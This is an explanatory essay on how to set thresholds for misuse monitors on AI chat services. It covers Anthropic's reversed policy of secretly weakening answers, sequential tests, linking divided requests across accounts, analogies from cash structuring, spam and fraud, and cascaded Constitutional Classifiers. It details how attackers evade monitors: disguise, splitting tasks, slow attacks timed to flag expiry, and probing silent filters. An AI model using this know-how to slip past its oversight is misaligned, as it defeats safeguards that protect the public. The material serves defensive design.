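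Protest began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several critics. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes Interconnects, called the policy "appalling" and "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for frontier research but would "sabotage others who try". Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes a more practical worry, that academics could no longer benchmark the model properly. A researcher can't tell whether a poor answer reflects the model's ability or the hidden safeguard.

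Anthropic reversed the policy within about two days. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman, adding that "users may experience more false positives" while the company refined its classifiers. By June 11, Anthropic had revised its *System Card* (2026). Flagged requests in the company's apps would now visibly go to the older model, and developers would get a refusal along with the general reason for it.

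*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation for originally choosing invisible safeguards: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust." The company added that making visible safeguards robust takes time, whereas invisible ones could be narrower and so allow a quick launch with very few false positives.

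This reasoning is sound but incomplete. On the chat service, a safety margin wide enough to offset a disguise of 0.5 added about 24,000 false flags a day. If attackers could learn that disguise only from visible flags, hiding the flags would avoid the extra false ones until attackers noticed that their answers had got worse. But a well-funded AI developer is much more likely to notice than a student with a harmless question, because measuring models is part of the developer's job.

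Hidden false positives are also worse for the user. mkotlikov's *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* argues that people can recover from a visible false positive but can't detect a silent one. Someone whose request visibly goes to a weaker model can rephrase it, complain or use another service, but someone who unknowingly gets a deliberately weakened answer may build on it. The operator loses too, because users can't report mistakes they don't know about and outsiders can't check a promise that mistakes are rare.

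The episode provides little evidence of how many false positives visibility adds. Anthropic estimated how much traffic the hidden version would affect, but gave no matching figure for the visible one in its statements on the reversal. There was also little time to compare the two, because on June 12 the US government applied export controls to the model and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until July 1 (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Extra false positives also needn't be permanent. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions visibly blocked, and later cut those fallbacks by about 85%, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

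People objected to more than the secrecy. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction on AI development altogether, and Howard objected mostly on competition grounds. By contrast, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* calls the restriction legitimate but says hiding it was a serious mistake. In a note added to Interconnects on June 11, Lambert credited the company with changing quickly but wrote that it did "not fully address the trust that has been broken".

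Much of the anger was also about secretly giving users a worse answer while presenting it as a normal one. Secretly flagging the conversation for a reviewer while giving the user the model's full answer would not have misled anyone about the answer's quality, but it also would not have stopped the user from getting the help.

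## How should repeated or divided attempts be counted?

The examples so far have mostly given each conversation one score and one decision. But people send many messages, and small error rates add up. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless messages, someone who sends 1,000 of them has a 39% chance of at least one false flag:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1,000 ≈ 0.39.

To reduce that chance to 1%, the monitor would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1 message in 100,000. If message scores followed the same two bell curves as the chat service's conversation scores, this would require a threshold of about 4.26, and the monitor would catch only 10% of harmful messages.

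Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of being caught. At a threshold of 3.72, the chat service's monitor catches 23.6% of attacks. An attacker who tries three times is caught at least once with probability 55%, and one who tries ten times with probability 93%. This helps the defender only if the attacker needs more than one success, because three tries also give a 99% chance that at least one gets through.

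These figures assume that the tries are independent, and often they aren't. An attacker who finds a wording that scores low will use it again. Suppose the monitor catches half of the attackers on 45% of tries and the other half, who are better at disguise, on 3%. The average is still 24%, but the chance of catching an attacker at least once in ten tries falls from 93% to 63%.

False flags cluster in the same way. An average rate of 0.05% could mean that 1 user in 50 has a rate of 2.5%, perhaps because they work in security, and everyone else has none. Over 1,000 messages each, only 2% of users would then get a false flag, compared with 39% if everyone had the same rate, but those users would average 25 each.

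### Adding up weak evidence

Counting flags ignores every message that scores just below the threshold. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, uses all the scores. Suppose an attacker's messages score only 0.5 standard deviations higher on average than harmless ones. A threshold of 3.09 would catch about 1 in 200 of them. The test instead keeps a running total for each account:

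1. Start the total at zero.
2. After each message, add the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is 0.5s − 0.125 for a score of s.
3. Flag the account if the total reaches an upper limit, clear it if the total falls to a lower limit, and otherwise wait for the next message.

Scores of 1.2, −0.4 and 2.0, for example, add 0.475, −0.325 and 0.875, for a total of 1.025. The limits depend on the false alarm rate α and the miss rate β that the operator will accept:

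upper limit = ln((1 − β) / α), lower limit = ln(β / (1 − α)).

For a false alarm rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 10%, the limits are about 6.8 and −2.3. Each message from an attacker adds 0.125 on average. When the test stops, an attacker's total is about 6.8 with probability 90% and about −2.3 with probability 10%. The average is about 5.9, so the test takes about 5.9/0.125 = 47 messages on average. It clears a harmless account after about 18. Both message counts are slightly too low, because the total usually overshoots the limit. A test that used a fixed number of messages would need 77 for the same error rates. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with these error rates needs fewer observations on average.

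The test is much faster with a stronger signal. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) uses it to find computers that scan a network for weak points by trying to connect to many addresses. If a scanner's attempts fail 80% of the time and an ordinary computer's fail 20% of the time, four failures in a row multiply the odds that a computer is a scanner by 256, a factor of four for each failure. In practice, Jung and colleagues needed only four or five attempts to detect a scanner.

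The test has the same base-rate problem as a single threshold. If 1 account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, only about 8% of the accounts the test flags will belong to attackers. The test also compares everyone with the average harmless user. A security researcher whose harmless messages average a score of 1 would add 0.375 to the total per message and reach the upper limit after about 18 messages, sooner than the attacker would.

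### Misuse that begins midway

Wald's test stops watching an account once it has cleared it. An attacker could behave well for the first 20 messages, or steal an account that has been harmless for years. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, never clears anyone. It resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

new total = max(0, old total + logarithm of the likelihood ratio).

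Years of good behaviour therefore can't offset an attacker's later suspicious messages. For the same weak signal, a limit of about 5 gives one false alarm per 2,000 harmless messages on average and detects an attack about 36 messages after it starts. A threshold on single messages with the same rate of false alarms would take about 380 messages.

*SafeDream* (2026) applies CUSUM to conversations in which the user works towards a harmful request over several turns. It converts each turn's risk score to log-odds, subtracts the average for harmless conversations, and adds the result to a running total. When the total is high but below the alarm threshold, the system runs a further check that tries to predict where the conversation is going.

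CUSUM will raise a false alarm on any account that stays active long enough, so the operator has to decide how often to allow one. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) shows how to set a limit that keeps the chance of a false alarm below a chosen level.

### When attackers choose the moment

A lower limit shortens the delay before an alarm but causes more false alarms. Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, worked out the best balance for a water network whose pressure sensors an attacker can tamper with. Tampering does more damage in hours when people use more water. The attacker knows the threshold, starts at whichever hour will do the most damage before the alarm, and continues until then. If investigating a false alarm costs C, the defender's loss over 24 hours is

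24 × C × false positive rate + damage before detection.

The most sensitive setting detects attacks immediately but has a false positive rate of 95%. The least sensitive setting has a false positive rate of 2% but takes 23 hours to detect attacks.

The algorithm for finding the best fixed threshold tries every possible delay, finds the attacker's best starting hour for each, and keeps the delay with the smallest loss. When C is 8, the best delay is six hours. The attacker then starts at hour 9 and does 99 units of damage, and the total loss is 181.86.

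A second algorithm lets the threshold change from hour to hour. It caps the damage that any attack can do, then works backwards from the last hour to find the schedule of thresholds with the lowest loss that keeps damage within the cap. It repeats this for every possible cap and picks the schedule with the lowest total loss. When each change of threshold adds 10 to the loss, the best schedule allows a delay of 23 hours until hour 11, one hour from hour 12 to hour 15, and three hours for most of the rest of the day. The worst attack then does 39 units of damage, and the loss falls by 24% to 138.88.

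All of that saving comes from stopping the worst attack sooner. False alarms and threshold changes together cost about 100, more than the 83 that false alarms cost under the fixed threshold. If each change cost 45 or more, a fixed threshold would be the best schedule.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested this only in simulation, with a demand curve that both sides knew in advance. Few AI companies can predict their most dangerous hours so well, but the others might still use the idea for known periods of higher risk, such as the weeks after someone discloses a serious software flaw that many organisations haven't yet fixed.

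### Linking requests and accounts

Adding up scores works only if each message provides at least a little evidence. If an attacker divides a harmful task into requests that innocent people make just as often, each request has a likelihood ratio of 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the total does not change. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people who got remote jobs under false identities by asking a model for cover letters and answers to interview questions. Only the combination is suspicious, so the monitor has to consider the requests together.

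Divided attempts are easiest to count when all the pieces are in one conversation. Pramod and colleagues had nine models judge either the latest message alone or the whole conversation so far. On divided tasks, including the earlier messages raised the area under the ROC curve for all nine models, by 0.033 to 0.089.

Linking pieces of an attack from different accounts is harder. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that scores each request and groups it with similar requests from other users. If the highest scores in a group add up to a large enough total, or a single request looks suspicious enough, a second model reads the related requests together. They hid simulated cyberattacks among 100 times as many harmless conversations. The monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks and wrongly refused a request in 1.47%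 of harmless conversations. The best monitor that read each conversation separately caught 55% at the same false positive rate.

That is a useful gain, but a false-positive rate of 1.47% would mean 14,700 false flags a day on the chat service. The gain might also be smaller there, because Brown and colleagues found that it shrank as harmless traffic grew, and the chat service has 10,000 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

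An attack gets through if the monitor fails to link the attacker's accounts, but linking unrelated users adds their false flags together. At a false-flag rate of 0.05% per message, 50 colleagues who share a network address and send 1,000 harmless messages each would have about 25 false flags in total.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove a limit on what any monitor can do if it can't tell an attacker's accounts from innocent new ones. To stop a divided task, the operator has to block at least one of its pieces, preferably the one that the fewest innocent people ask for. If D innocent people ask for that piece and the operator is willing to block B of them on average, an attacker who tries once succeeds with probability of at least

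1 − B/D.

To halve the attacker's chance of success, the operator would have to block half of those innocent requests. Attackers who can retry succeed even more often. Sun and colleagues tested ten monitoring policies, and none stopped the attacks while blocking at most 1% of innocent requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of other traffic. They conclude that the operator needs something beyond the requests themselves, such as reliable identity checks or a cost for opening new accounts.

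### What linking costs in privacy

A monitor can't link requests that the operator has already deleted. Anthropic used to let some business customers have their prompts and answers deleted as soon as the model responded. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring 30 days of storage for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks, such as espionage campaigns or hundreds of slight variations on one prompt, are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations by default, but a small group of reviewers can in cases such as an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

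Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models on these terms. The resulting compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November 2026. Customers can keep conversations in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys, and automated monitors look for patterns of misuse in a rolling window of traffic. When the monitors find one, they create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that these cases contain no prompts or responses, and that nobody at Anthropic or the cloud provider can review the conversations. OpenAI introduced a similar policy the month before Anthropic announced its own, according to The Stack.

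The customer's team is well placed to clear false positives because it knows what its employees are working on. It is also the right team to tell about stolen passwords or an AI agent that has exceeded its instructions. But sending the flag to the customer achieves little if the customer is the attacker, which may be one reason the system is open only to eligible organisations. If the monitors can analyse only one customer's data at a time, they will also miss an attack divided among several customers.

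For some kinds of misuse, an operator could store much less. CUSUM needs only one number per account, so the operator could delete each message after scoring it. *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy* (2025) studies such tests under a stricter rule that limits how much any one observation can affect the result. But the operator can't detect a task divided into innocent-looking pieces from a single number. Users would also have nothing specific to appeal against, and the operator couldn't rescore deleted messages when the monitor improves.

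### How long a flag should count

Many services use strike rules, which restrict or close an account after a set number of flags. These rules are easy to explain, but how strongly a given number of strikes suggests an attacker depends on how many conversations the account has had. Suppose 1 account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, every conversation on such an account is harmful, and the scores are independent. At a threshold of 3.09, an account with one flag in one conversation has a 4.4% chance of belonging to an attacker. With two flags in two conversations, the chance is 96%. With two flags in 12 conversations, it is only about 4%, because the monitor would normally have flagged an attacker more often.

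A rule that allows for this is fairer to heavy users, but attackers can exploit it by adding harmless messages. In the CUSUM example, a message that scores 3 adds 1.375 to the total, and 11 ordinary messages cancel that increase.

Clustering matters even more for strike rules. Under Meta's limit of seven violations, a user who sent 1,000 harmless messages would have about a one in a million chance of reaching the limit if false flags were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.05%. If false flags instead clustered on users who averaged 25 each, nearly all of those users would reach it.

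Old flags also have to expire. Someone who has 100 harmless conversations a month on the chat service, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, gets about six false flags in five years. If three flags closed an account and flags never expired, this person would have a 94% chance of losing the account in that time. If flags expired after 30 days, the chance would be about 3%. Brown and colleagues had a similar problem when ambiguous examples stayed in their monitor's memory for too long and caused many false positives.

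Letting flags expire also helps patient attackers. At a detection rate of 46%, an attacker who stops after two flags gets about two attacks through in total if flags never expire. If flags expire after 30 days, the attacker can wait and start again, and gets about 28 attacks through in a year. A post by Sashank (2014) on the mailing list of Snort, a program that detects network intrusions, quotes the same criticism from Jung and colleagues, that attackers who know the length of Snort's window can escape by scanning more slowly.

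Gradually reducing the weight of old flags doesn't remove this problem. Suppose the evidence against an account loses half its weight every 30 days and the limit is 6.8. An attacker could send a message that scores 3 every 30 days without reaching the limit, if their other messages scored zero. Any rule that discounts old evidence allows some steady rate of misuse. That may be acceptable for spam, but not where a single success could be catastrophic.

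Reviewing flags makes the choice easier. Most flags are false, and a flag shouldn't count once a reviewer has cleared it. The operator can then keep counting confirmed flags for years with little risk to honest users, though this deters only attackers who can't easily replace a closed account. Anthropic's *API and data retention* similarly allows the company to keep flagged sessions for up to two years, compared with 30 days for other conversations with its most capable models, although an automated flag is enough for the longer period.

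## What happened to thresholds in spam filtering, payment fraud and cash reporting?

People were splitting suspicious activity into smaller pieces long before AI. In 1972, under the Bank Secrecy Act, the US Treasury began requiring banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. The limit was public, and by the mid-1980s criminals were breaking large deposits into smaller ones to stay below it (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2023, *Searching for Smurfs*). This is known as structuring, or smurfing.

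Congress outlawed structuring in 1986. The next year, the Treasury told banks to add up all the cash transactions they knew one person had made in a day, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). Banks must also file suspicious activity reports, which depend on their own judgement. A bank has to file one if it has reason to suspect that transactions totalling at least $5,000 are designed to evade the $10,000 rule.

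According to FinCEN (2025), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, someone who divides cash among several banks and several days to avoid a report is structuring, even if no bank ever receives more than $10,000. *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on several different days. But a deposit near the limit doesn't alone require a suspicious activity report, because a restaurant might take in $9,900 from ordinary sales.

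Even deliberate structuring is weak evidence of another crime. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined a sample of structuring cases in which the IRS had seized money, and found that about 91% involved legally earned money.

Relying on judgement also lets each bank set its own threshold, which may depend on what the bank fears. *How strong are international standards in practice?* (Nershi, 2025) notes that Swiss institutions report only after a thorough investigation, while American ones often report on a first impression. US institutions filed about 4.1 million suspicious activity reports in 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). "Transactions below the CTR threshold", the $10,000 limit for currency transaction reports, made up 8.65% of the categories that banks and credit unions selected.

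According to *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024), banks are good at spotting structured deposits because software can easily track their size and frequency. It also says that criminals often avoid the tedium of structuring by mixing their cash with the takings of a restaurant or concert venue.

### Measuring the gathering below a limit

Banks rarely share their customers' transactions, so some of the best measurements come from cryptocurrency exchanges. Under international standards adopted in 2019, exchanges should check the identity of customers making transactions of 1,000 dollars or euros or more. Some countries required checks on everyone instead, and others didn't yet require any checks. Nershi collected trades from July to September 2020 and compared the number just below 1,000 with the number expected from a smooth curve.

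Trades clustered below the limit on exchanges that used it, but not on exchanges that checked everyone or no one. Trades of Ethereum for yen were an exception. After the British Virgin Islands introduced the limit during the study, the share of Bitcoin trades in the last $10 below it rose by 7.6 percentage points compared with unregulated exchanges, counting only trades within a $500 band around the limit. Nershi found no such change below $500 or $1,500, so a preference for round numbers doesn't explain the increase.

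The size of the effect is less clear. Nershi describes most of the estimates as two to three times as many trades as expected. But the formula adds up the extra trades in the ten $10 bins below the limit, then divides by the number expected in just one bin. An estimate of 2 to 3 would therefore mean 20–30% more trades than expected in that $100 range, which fits the results from the British Virgin Islands better.

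Some customers avoided the check even though it was free and they had to pass it only once. Many may have been ordinary people who value their privacy. In the earlier example, only attackers moved to just below the chat service's threshold. If harmless users move too, activity just below a public limit is a much less reliable sign of harm.

Jensen and colleagues checked whether transactions clustered below secret thresholds at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. They found no clustering in roughly 300,000 transactions from 2019, and the pattern didn't change when the bank moved its threshold. This suggests that the thresholds hadn't leaked, but it can't rule out that a few criminals knew them. In simulations, the method reliably detected structuring when criminals split 0.5% of transactions. At 0.1%, it detected structuring only in the larger of the two simulated data sets,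 and only with some settings. If 1 transaction in 10,000 (0.01%) were an attack, as on the chat service, the method would probably miss it.

### A limit that inflation has lowered

The US cash reporting limit is still $10,000, as the House Financial Services Committee (2026) complained in a letter to FinCEN in June. Adjusted for inflation, the 1972 limit would have been about $72,880 in 2023, so inflation alone has made the rule roughly seven times stricter. GAO estimates that an inflation-adjusted limit would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% each year since 2014. Institutions filed about 21.5 million reports in 2025, according to a letter from lawmakers described by Orrick (2026).

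Law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to open only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. That alone doesn't show that the reporting threshold is useless, because deterring criminals also lowers the share of reports that involve crime. The IRS says that in 46% of the criminal investigations it opened in fiscal year 2025, the main subject had a cash report for less than $20,000, but this figure doesn't show how many investigations needed those reports.

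A higher cash reporting threshold now seems fairly likely. A Senate bill would raise it to $30,000, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025). A House committee approved its own bill, *H. R. 1799* (2026), in March. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering higher thresholds and might consider how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

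Near the Mexican border, the government has instead lowered the cash reporting limit for businesses such as money transfer shops. A 2025 order covering parts of California and Texas set it at $200, and officials raised it to $1,000 six months later to reduce the burden on legitimate businesses, according to *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold*. Blankenship (2026), in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*, describes a similar order for parts of Texas and New Mexico. Different limits for different places make sense if risk varies enough between them, but they also give criminals a reason to move their cash to places with higher limits.

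### Spam filters and the words that fooled them

Early spam filters also relied on scores and fixed cutoffs. SpamAssassin, a free filter first released in 2001, adds up points for suspicious features and, by default, marks a message as spam at 5 points. Its documentation calls this setting quite aggressive and suggests 8 or 10 for an internet provider. Anyone can download the program, so a spammer could score a message privately before sending it.

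Spammers without a copy of the filter were largely guessing at first, because filtered messages disappeared without any signal, according to the website 150sec. At MIT's 2004 spam conference, the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed how valuable a signal would be. He sent a filter thousands of copies of one message, each with different random words added, then trained a second filter on which copies got through. The second filter found words that helped spam pass. This is a good reason to file spam silently instead of rejecting it, although spammers can weaken that defence by checking test mailboxes.

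*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) was one of the first papers to model the contest between spam filters and spammers as a formal game. The filter adds up evidence from each word and compares the total with a threshold based on how harmful its mistakes are. The spammer knows how the filter works and looks for the cheapest changes that would get a message below the threshold, but gives up if they cost more than the message is worth.

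The filter can anticipate those changes. When a message looks harmless, the filter identifies the spam messages that a spammer would have turned into exactly that text and counts their probabilities as evidence of spam. Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones, letting the spammer change or add up to 20 words per message.

| Spammer's method | Spam missed by the ordinary filter, of 481 | Spam missed by the filter that anticipates changes |
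|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | not tested |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words defeated the ordinary filter completely, but the filter designed to account for added words did about as well as it would have without them. It also stopped flagging the two legitimate messages that the ordinary filter had flagged. Spammers rarely send a message unaltered if it would be caught, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be legitimate.

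These results are probably too optimistic for real mail, because the filter was given the exact penalty the spammer faced for each change, and the spammer assumed the filter was an ordinary one. When Dalvi and colleagues let both keep adapting, the two sides never reached a stable state. The filter stopped treating the added words as signs of legitimate mail, so the spammer dropped them. Few of those words then appeared in spam, so the next filter treated them as signs of legitimate mail again.

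The data researcher Tom Fawcett warned in 2003 that most research treated spam filtering as a fixed text-sorting problem. In real mailboxes, the proportion of spam changes, losing a message harms some people more than others, topics come and go, and spammers react to filters. Private mail is also hard to share. The legitimate messages in the test above came from a linguistics mailing list, which doesn't resemble a typical inbox.

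Retraining helps filters keep up but needs fresh labels. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) notes that these labels are expensive to collect. It tests a group of classifiers that can detect when their performance may be slipping and retrain themselves. Large mail providers get many labels free from users who press "spam" or "not spam".

They also began judging the sender along with the text. In 2006 Brad Taylor of Google described how Gmail rated the domains that sent it mail, using its filter's past decisions and users' corrections. A spammer can change a few words with almost no effort, but earning a good reputation takes time and requires sending mail that people want.

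### Card payments and the price of an extra check

Fraudsters often start with a very small purchase to find out whether a stolen card number still works, a practice called card testing. The bank can't hide the result, because honest shoppers also need to know within seconds whether a payment went through.

A threshold on the amount alone would miss these tests. Banks and merchants therefore count attempts across cards, accounts and devices, so they face the same linking problems as a chat service. *Adversarial classification* (2018) gives the related example of fraudsters who learn that large payments attract attention and switch to smaller, more frequent ones. It has no data on how common this is, and banks have good reason not to publish any.

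Payment systems usually respond to a risk score by approving the payment, asking for more proof of identity, such as a code or a fingerprint, or refusing the payment. Most honest customers can pass the extra check, so it can have a low threshold, like a review on the chat service. Suppose the check always stops fraudsters but loses an average of €1 in sales for each honest customer checked. It is then worth using on a €100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 1%, and on a €500 payment if it is above about 0.2%.

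Since 2019, EU rules have generally required strong authentication for online payments, meaning at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone. A payment provider can skip this step for a payment that its real-time analysis rates as low-risk, but the largest payment it can exempt depends on the provider's measured fraud rate.

| Largest card payment the provider can exempt | Highest fraud rate allowed | That rate applied to the largest payment |
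|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | €0.13 |
| €250 | 0.06% | €0.15 |
| €500 | 0.01% | €0.05 |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent online card payments divided by the value of all the provider's online card payments, whether or not it authenticated them. A provider whose rate exceeds the limit for two quarters in a row has to stop using that exemption. Use of the exemption therefore depends on the provider's fraud rate, and a regulator does not need to inspect its scoring model. But a provider could offset heavy fraud among exempt payments with a large volume of well-protected ones.

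The bands are public, so a fraudster knows that a payment of €501 can't qualify for this exemption. A separate exemption covers payments of up to €30. To limit losses from fraudsters who make many small payments, it stops applying once payments since the last authentication exceed €100 in total or five in number, depending on which limit the provider uses.

There is some evidence that strong authentication reduces payment fraud. In 2024 the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported lower fraud rates for card payments with strong authentication than for those without it. Fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where strong authentication may not be required. Cross-border payments differ in other ways too, so authentication may explain only part of that gap.

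### How Facebook slowed attackers down

Facebook could hide more from attackers than a bank can. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes a system that ran 25 billion checks a day on what users read and posted. The paper divides each contest with attackers into four stages: an attack begins, Facebook detects it and prepares a response, the response blocks it, and the attackers notice and change their method. Attackers do most of their damage in the first two stages, so Facebook tried to shorten those and lengthen the other two.

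One way to delay attackers was to let the owner of a suspected phishing account see the account's messages while hiding them from everyone else. Another was to rely on features that were hard to change, such as an attack's network addresses, rather than its wording. Attackers could still route their traffic through other people's infected computers, but this was harder than adding punctuation to a message.

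Speed often mattered more than accuracy. Stein and colleagues would rather have a 2% false positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. In one phishing attack, the system didn't detect the problem until the eighth hour, when the attackers were already using stolen accounts to steal more.

Facebook also combined scores using rules that staff could change without restarting anything. In one example, a message containing a link went to the spam folder only if a fake-account score was above 0.41 and a bad-link score was above 0.74. Other responses included blocking an action, asking for proof of identity and disabling the account.

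Facebook could check whether a rule worked by withholding the response from a small group of users and comparing the results. This gave it labels that it couldn't collect when the filter acted. If the system blocks a friend request, for example, nobody learns whether the recipient would have rejected it. Stein and colleagues believe the system made Facebook safer, but they don't report how much abuse it prevented or how much each method contributed.

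### Comparing the four cases

| | Who knows the limit | Consequence of a flag for the attacker | How soon the attacker learns | How the operator learns about misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash reports | Everyone | A report to the government, possibly an investigation | Before acting | Rarely, mostly through investigations |
| Email spam | Usually only the provider | A lost message and a worse reputation | Within minutes, using a test mailbox | Users mark messages as spam |
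| Card payments | The bank knows its score cutoffs, everyone knows the EU bands | A refused payment and perhaps a cancelled card | Within seconds | Cardholders dispute charges, often weeks later |
| Facebook | Facebook | A hidden message or a lost account | Later, if the response is hidden | Users' reports and comparison groups |

People seem to cluster just below public limits even when avoiding them brings little benefit, so an operator facing rare, very severe harms should expect attackers to find and exploit any published threshold. It also seems worth copying the use of discretion; a chat service could ban splitting a request to evade its monitor and let reviewers act on attempts that never reach the threshold. Cases of structuring, where people split cash transactions to avoid reporting, suggest that the service should look for other evidence of harm before closing an account, since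 honest people also avoid scrutiny.

Using features that are hard to change should help against any attacker. It helps most when the operator can check identities or has known the customer for years. A patient attacker with a stolen account would still start with a good reputation, as the phishing attack on Facebook shows.

The thresholds don't carry over to safety monitors. Dalvi and colleagues treated losing a legitimate message as 10 to 1,000 times as bad as letting spam through, so their filters flagged a message only if it was at least 85% likely to be spam, or 99.8% at the strictest setting. On the chat service, where a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false flag, the threshold is about 0.1%. An 85% threshold would catch fewer than 2 of the service's 100 harmful conversations a day.

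Learning from losses is also much harder for the chat service. Mail providers, banks and Facebook could let some attacks succeed, collect complaints and adjust. If the chat service withheld its response to alarms for a random 1% of users, as Facebook did with its comparison groups, it would let through nearly one attack a day that it had already detected. That might be acceptable for spam, but not for attacks that could kill people.

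A rule like the EU's bands would fail for a similar reason. Suppose one conversation in 100 million led to a catastrophe. The chat service has about 90 million conversations a quarter, so it would have a 41% chance of no catastrophe in a given quarter and a 17% chance of none in two. A rule based on measured harm could then give the operator a more lenient threshold when it had only been lucky.

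## How have AI companies set thresholds for misuse monitors?

An AI company can't safely rely on real misses to learn how well its monitors catch requests for help with biological weapons. Anthropic has instead limited how often its monitors refuse ordinary requests, then paid people to try to get past the monitors. The monitors also have to be cheap to run, because nearly everything they screen is harmless.

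### Two monitors in a row

A cascade keeps the cost down. A cheap monitor screens every item and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate, more expensive monitor. If the cheap monitor costs c₁ per item, the expensive one costs c₂, and a share e of all items goes on to the second stage, then

average cost per item = c₁ + e × c₂.

The cascade flags an attack only if it gets past neither monitor, so

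overall detection rate = share of harmful items passed on × share of those that the second stage flags.

The overall false positive rate is the same product for harmless items.

If the chat service used its monitor as a first stage and passed on 5.5% of conversations, the first threshold would be about 1.6. The second stage would read 55,000 of the day's 1,000,000 conversations, including 92 of the 100 harmful ones. It could not catch the other eight because it would never see them. The service could then flag any escalated conversation whose two scores add up to at least 4.65. If the second monitor were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, the service would catch 80 harmful conversations and raise about 450 false flags. With that many false flags, the first monitor alone would catch only 37. Real monitors often make the same mistakes, so the gain would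 usually be smaller.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade of monitors built at Anthropic, with a different rule for setting the threshold at each stage. The researchers set the first threshold low enough to pass the vast majority of attacks from the company's earlier tests on to the next stage. This threshold can be much lower than one that leads to a refusal, because passing on a harmless conversation uses only some computing time. To cap false positives, they set the second threshold at the level where the second monitor, used alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT.

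The first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second, which cost roughly three times as much per item. By the formula, the cascade costs 43% as much as running the second monitor on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's cost, the same share Cunningham and colleagues report, so making that stage cheaper would save the most.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic calls these monitors Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", written rules about what to allow and block. They screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, which Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025, used one monitor for the user's request and another for the model's answer. It refused 0.38% of production traffic and added about 23% to the cost of running the model.

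Some attacks got through because neither the request nor the answer looked harmful alone, so Cunningham and colleagues built a monitor that reads the two together. They also found that disguise weakens the answers. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% and 32.3% under two kinds of disguise. This supports the earlier assumption that attackers often have to accept weaker help to get a lower score from the monitor. But the difference between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that weaken the answers less.

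The final system's first stage is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while writing an answer. This classifier is called a linear probe (unrelated to an attacker's probes). It adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues, using Google's open Gemma models as an example, estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token (a piece of a word), compared with 8 billion for a small separate language model.

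The activation classifier scores an answer continuously as the model writes it, so a long harmless answer gives it many chances to raise a false flag. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging scores over 16 tokens during training and using a similar running average in deployment, so a single odd word has little effect.

If the averaged score reaches the first threshold, a second classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines their scores:

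final score = 0.55 × activation score + 0.45 × second classifier's score.

The activation classifier's score and the second classifier's score are both log-odds. Combining them helps because the second classifier's errors resemble the activation classifier's less than they would resemble another language model's. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* compares escalation to passing a doubtful request to a manager instead of rejecting it.

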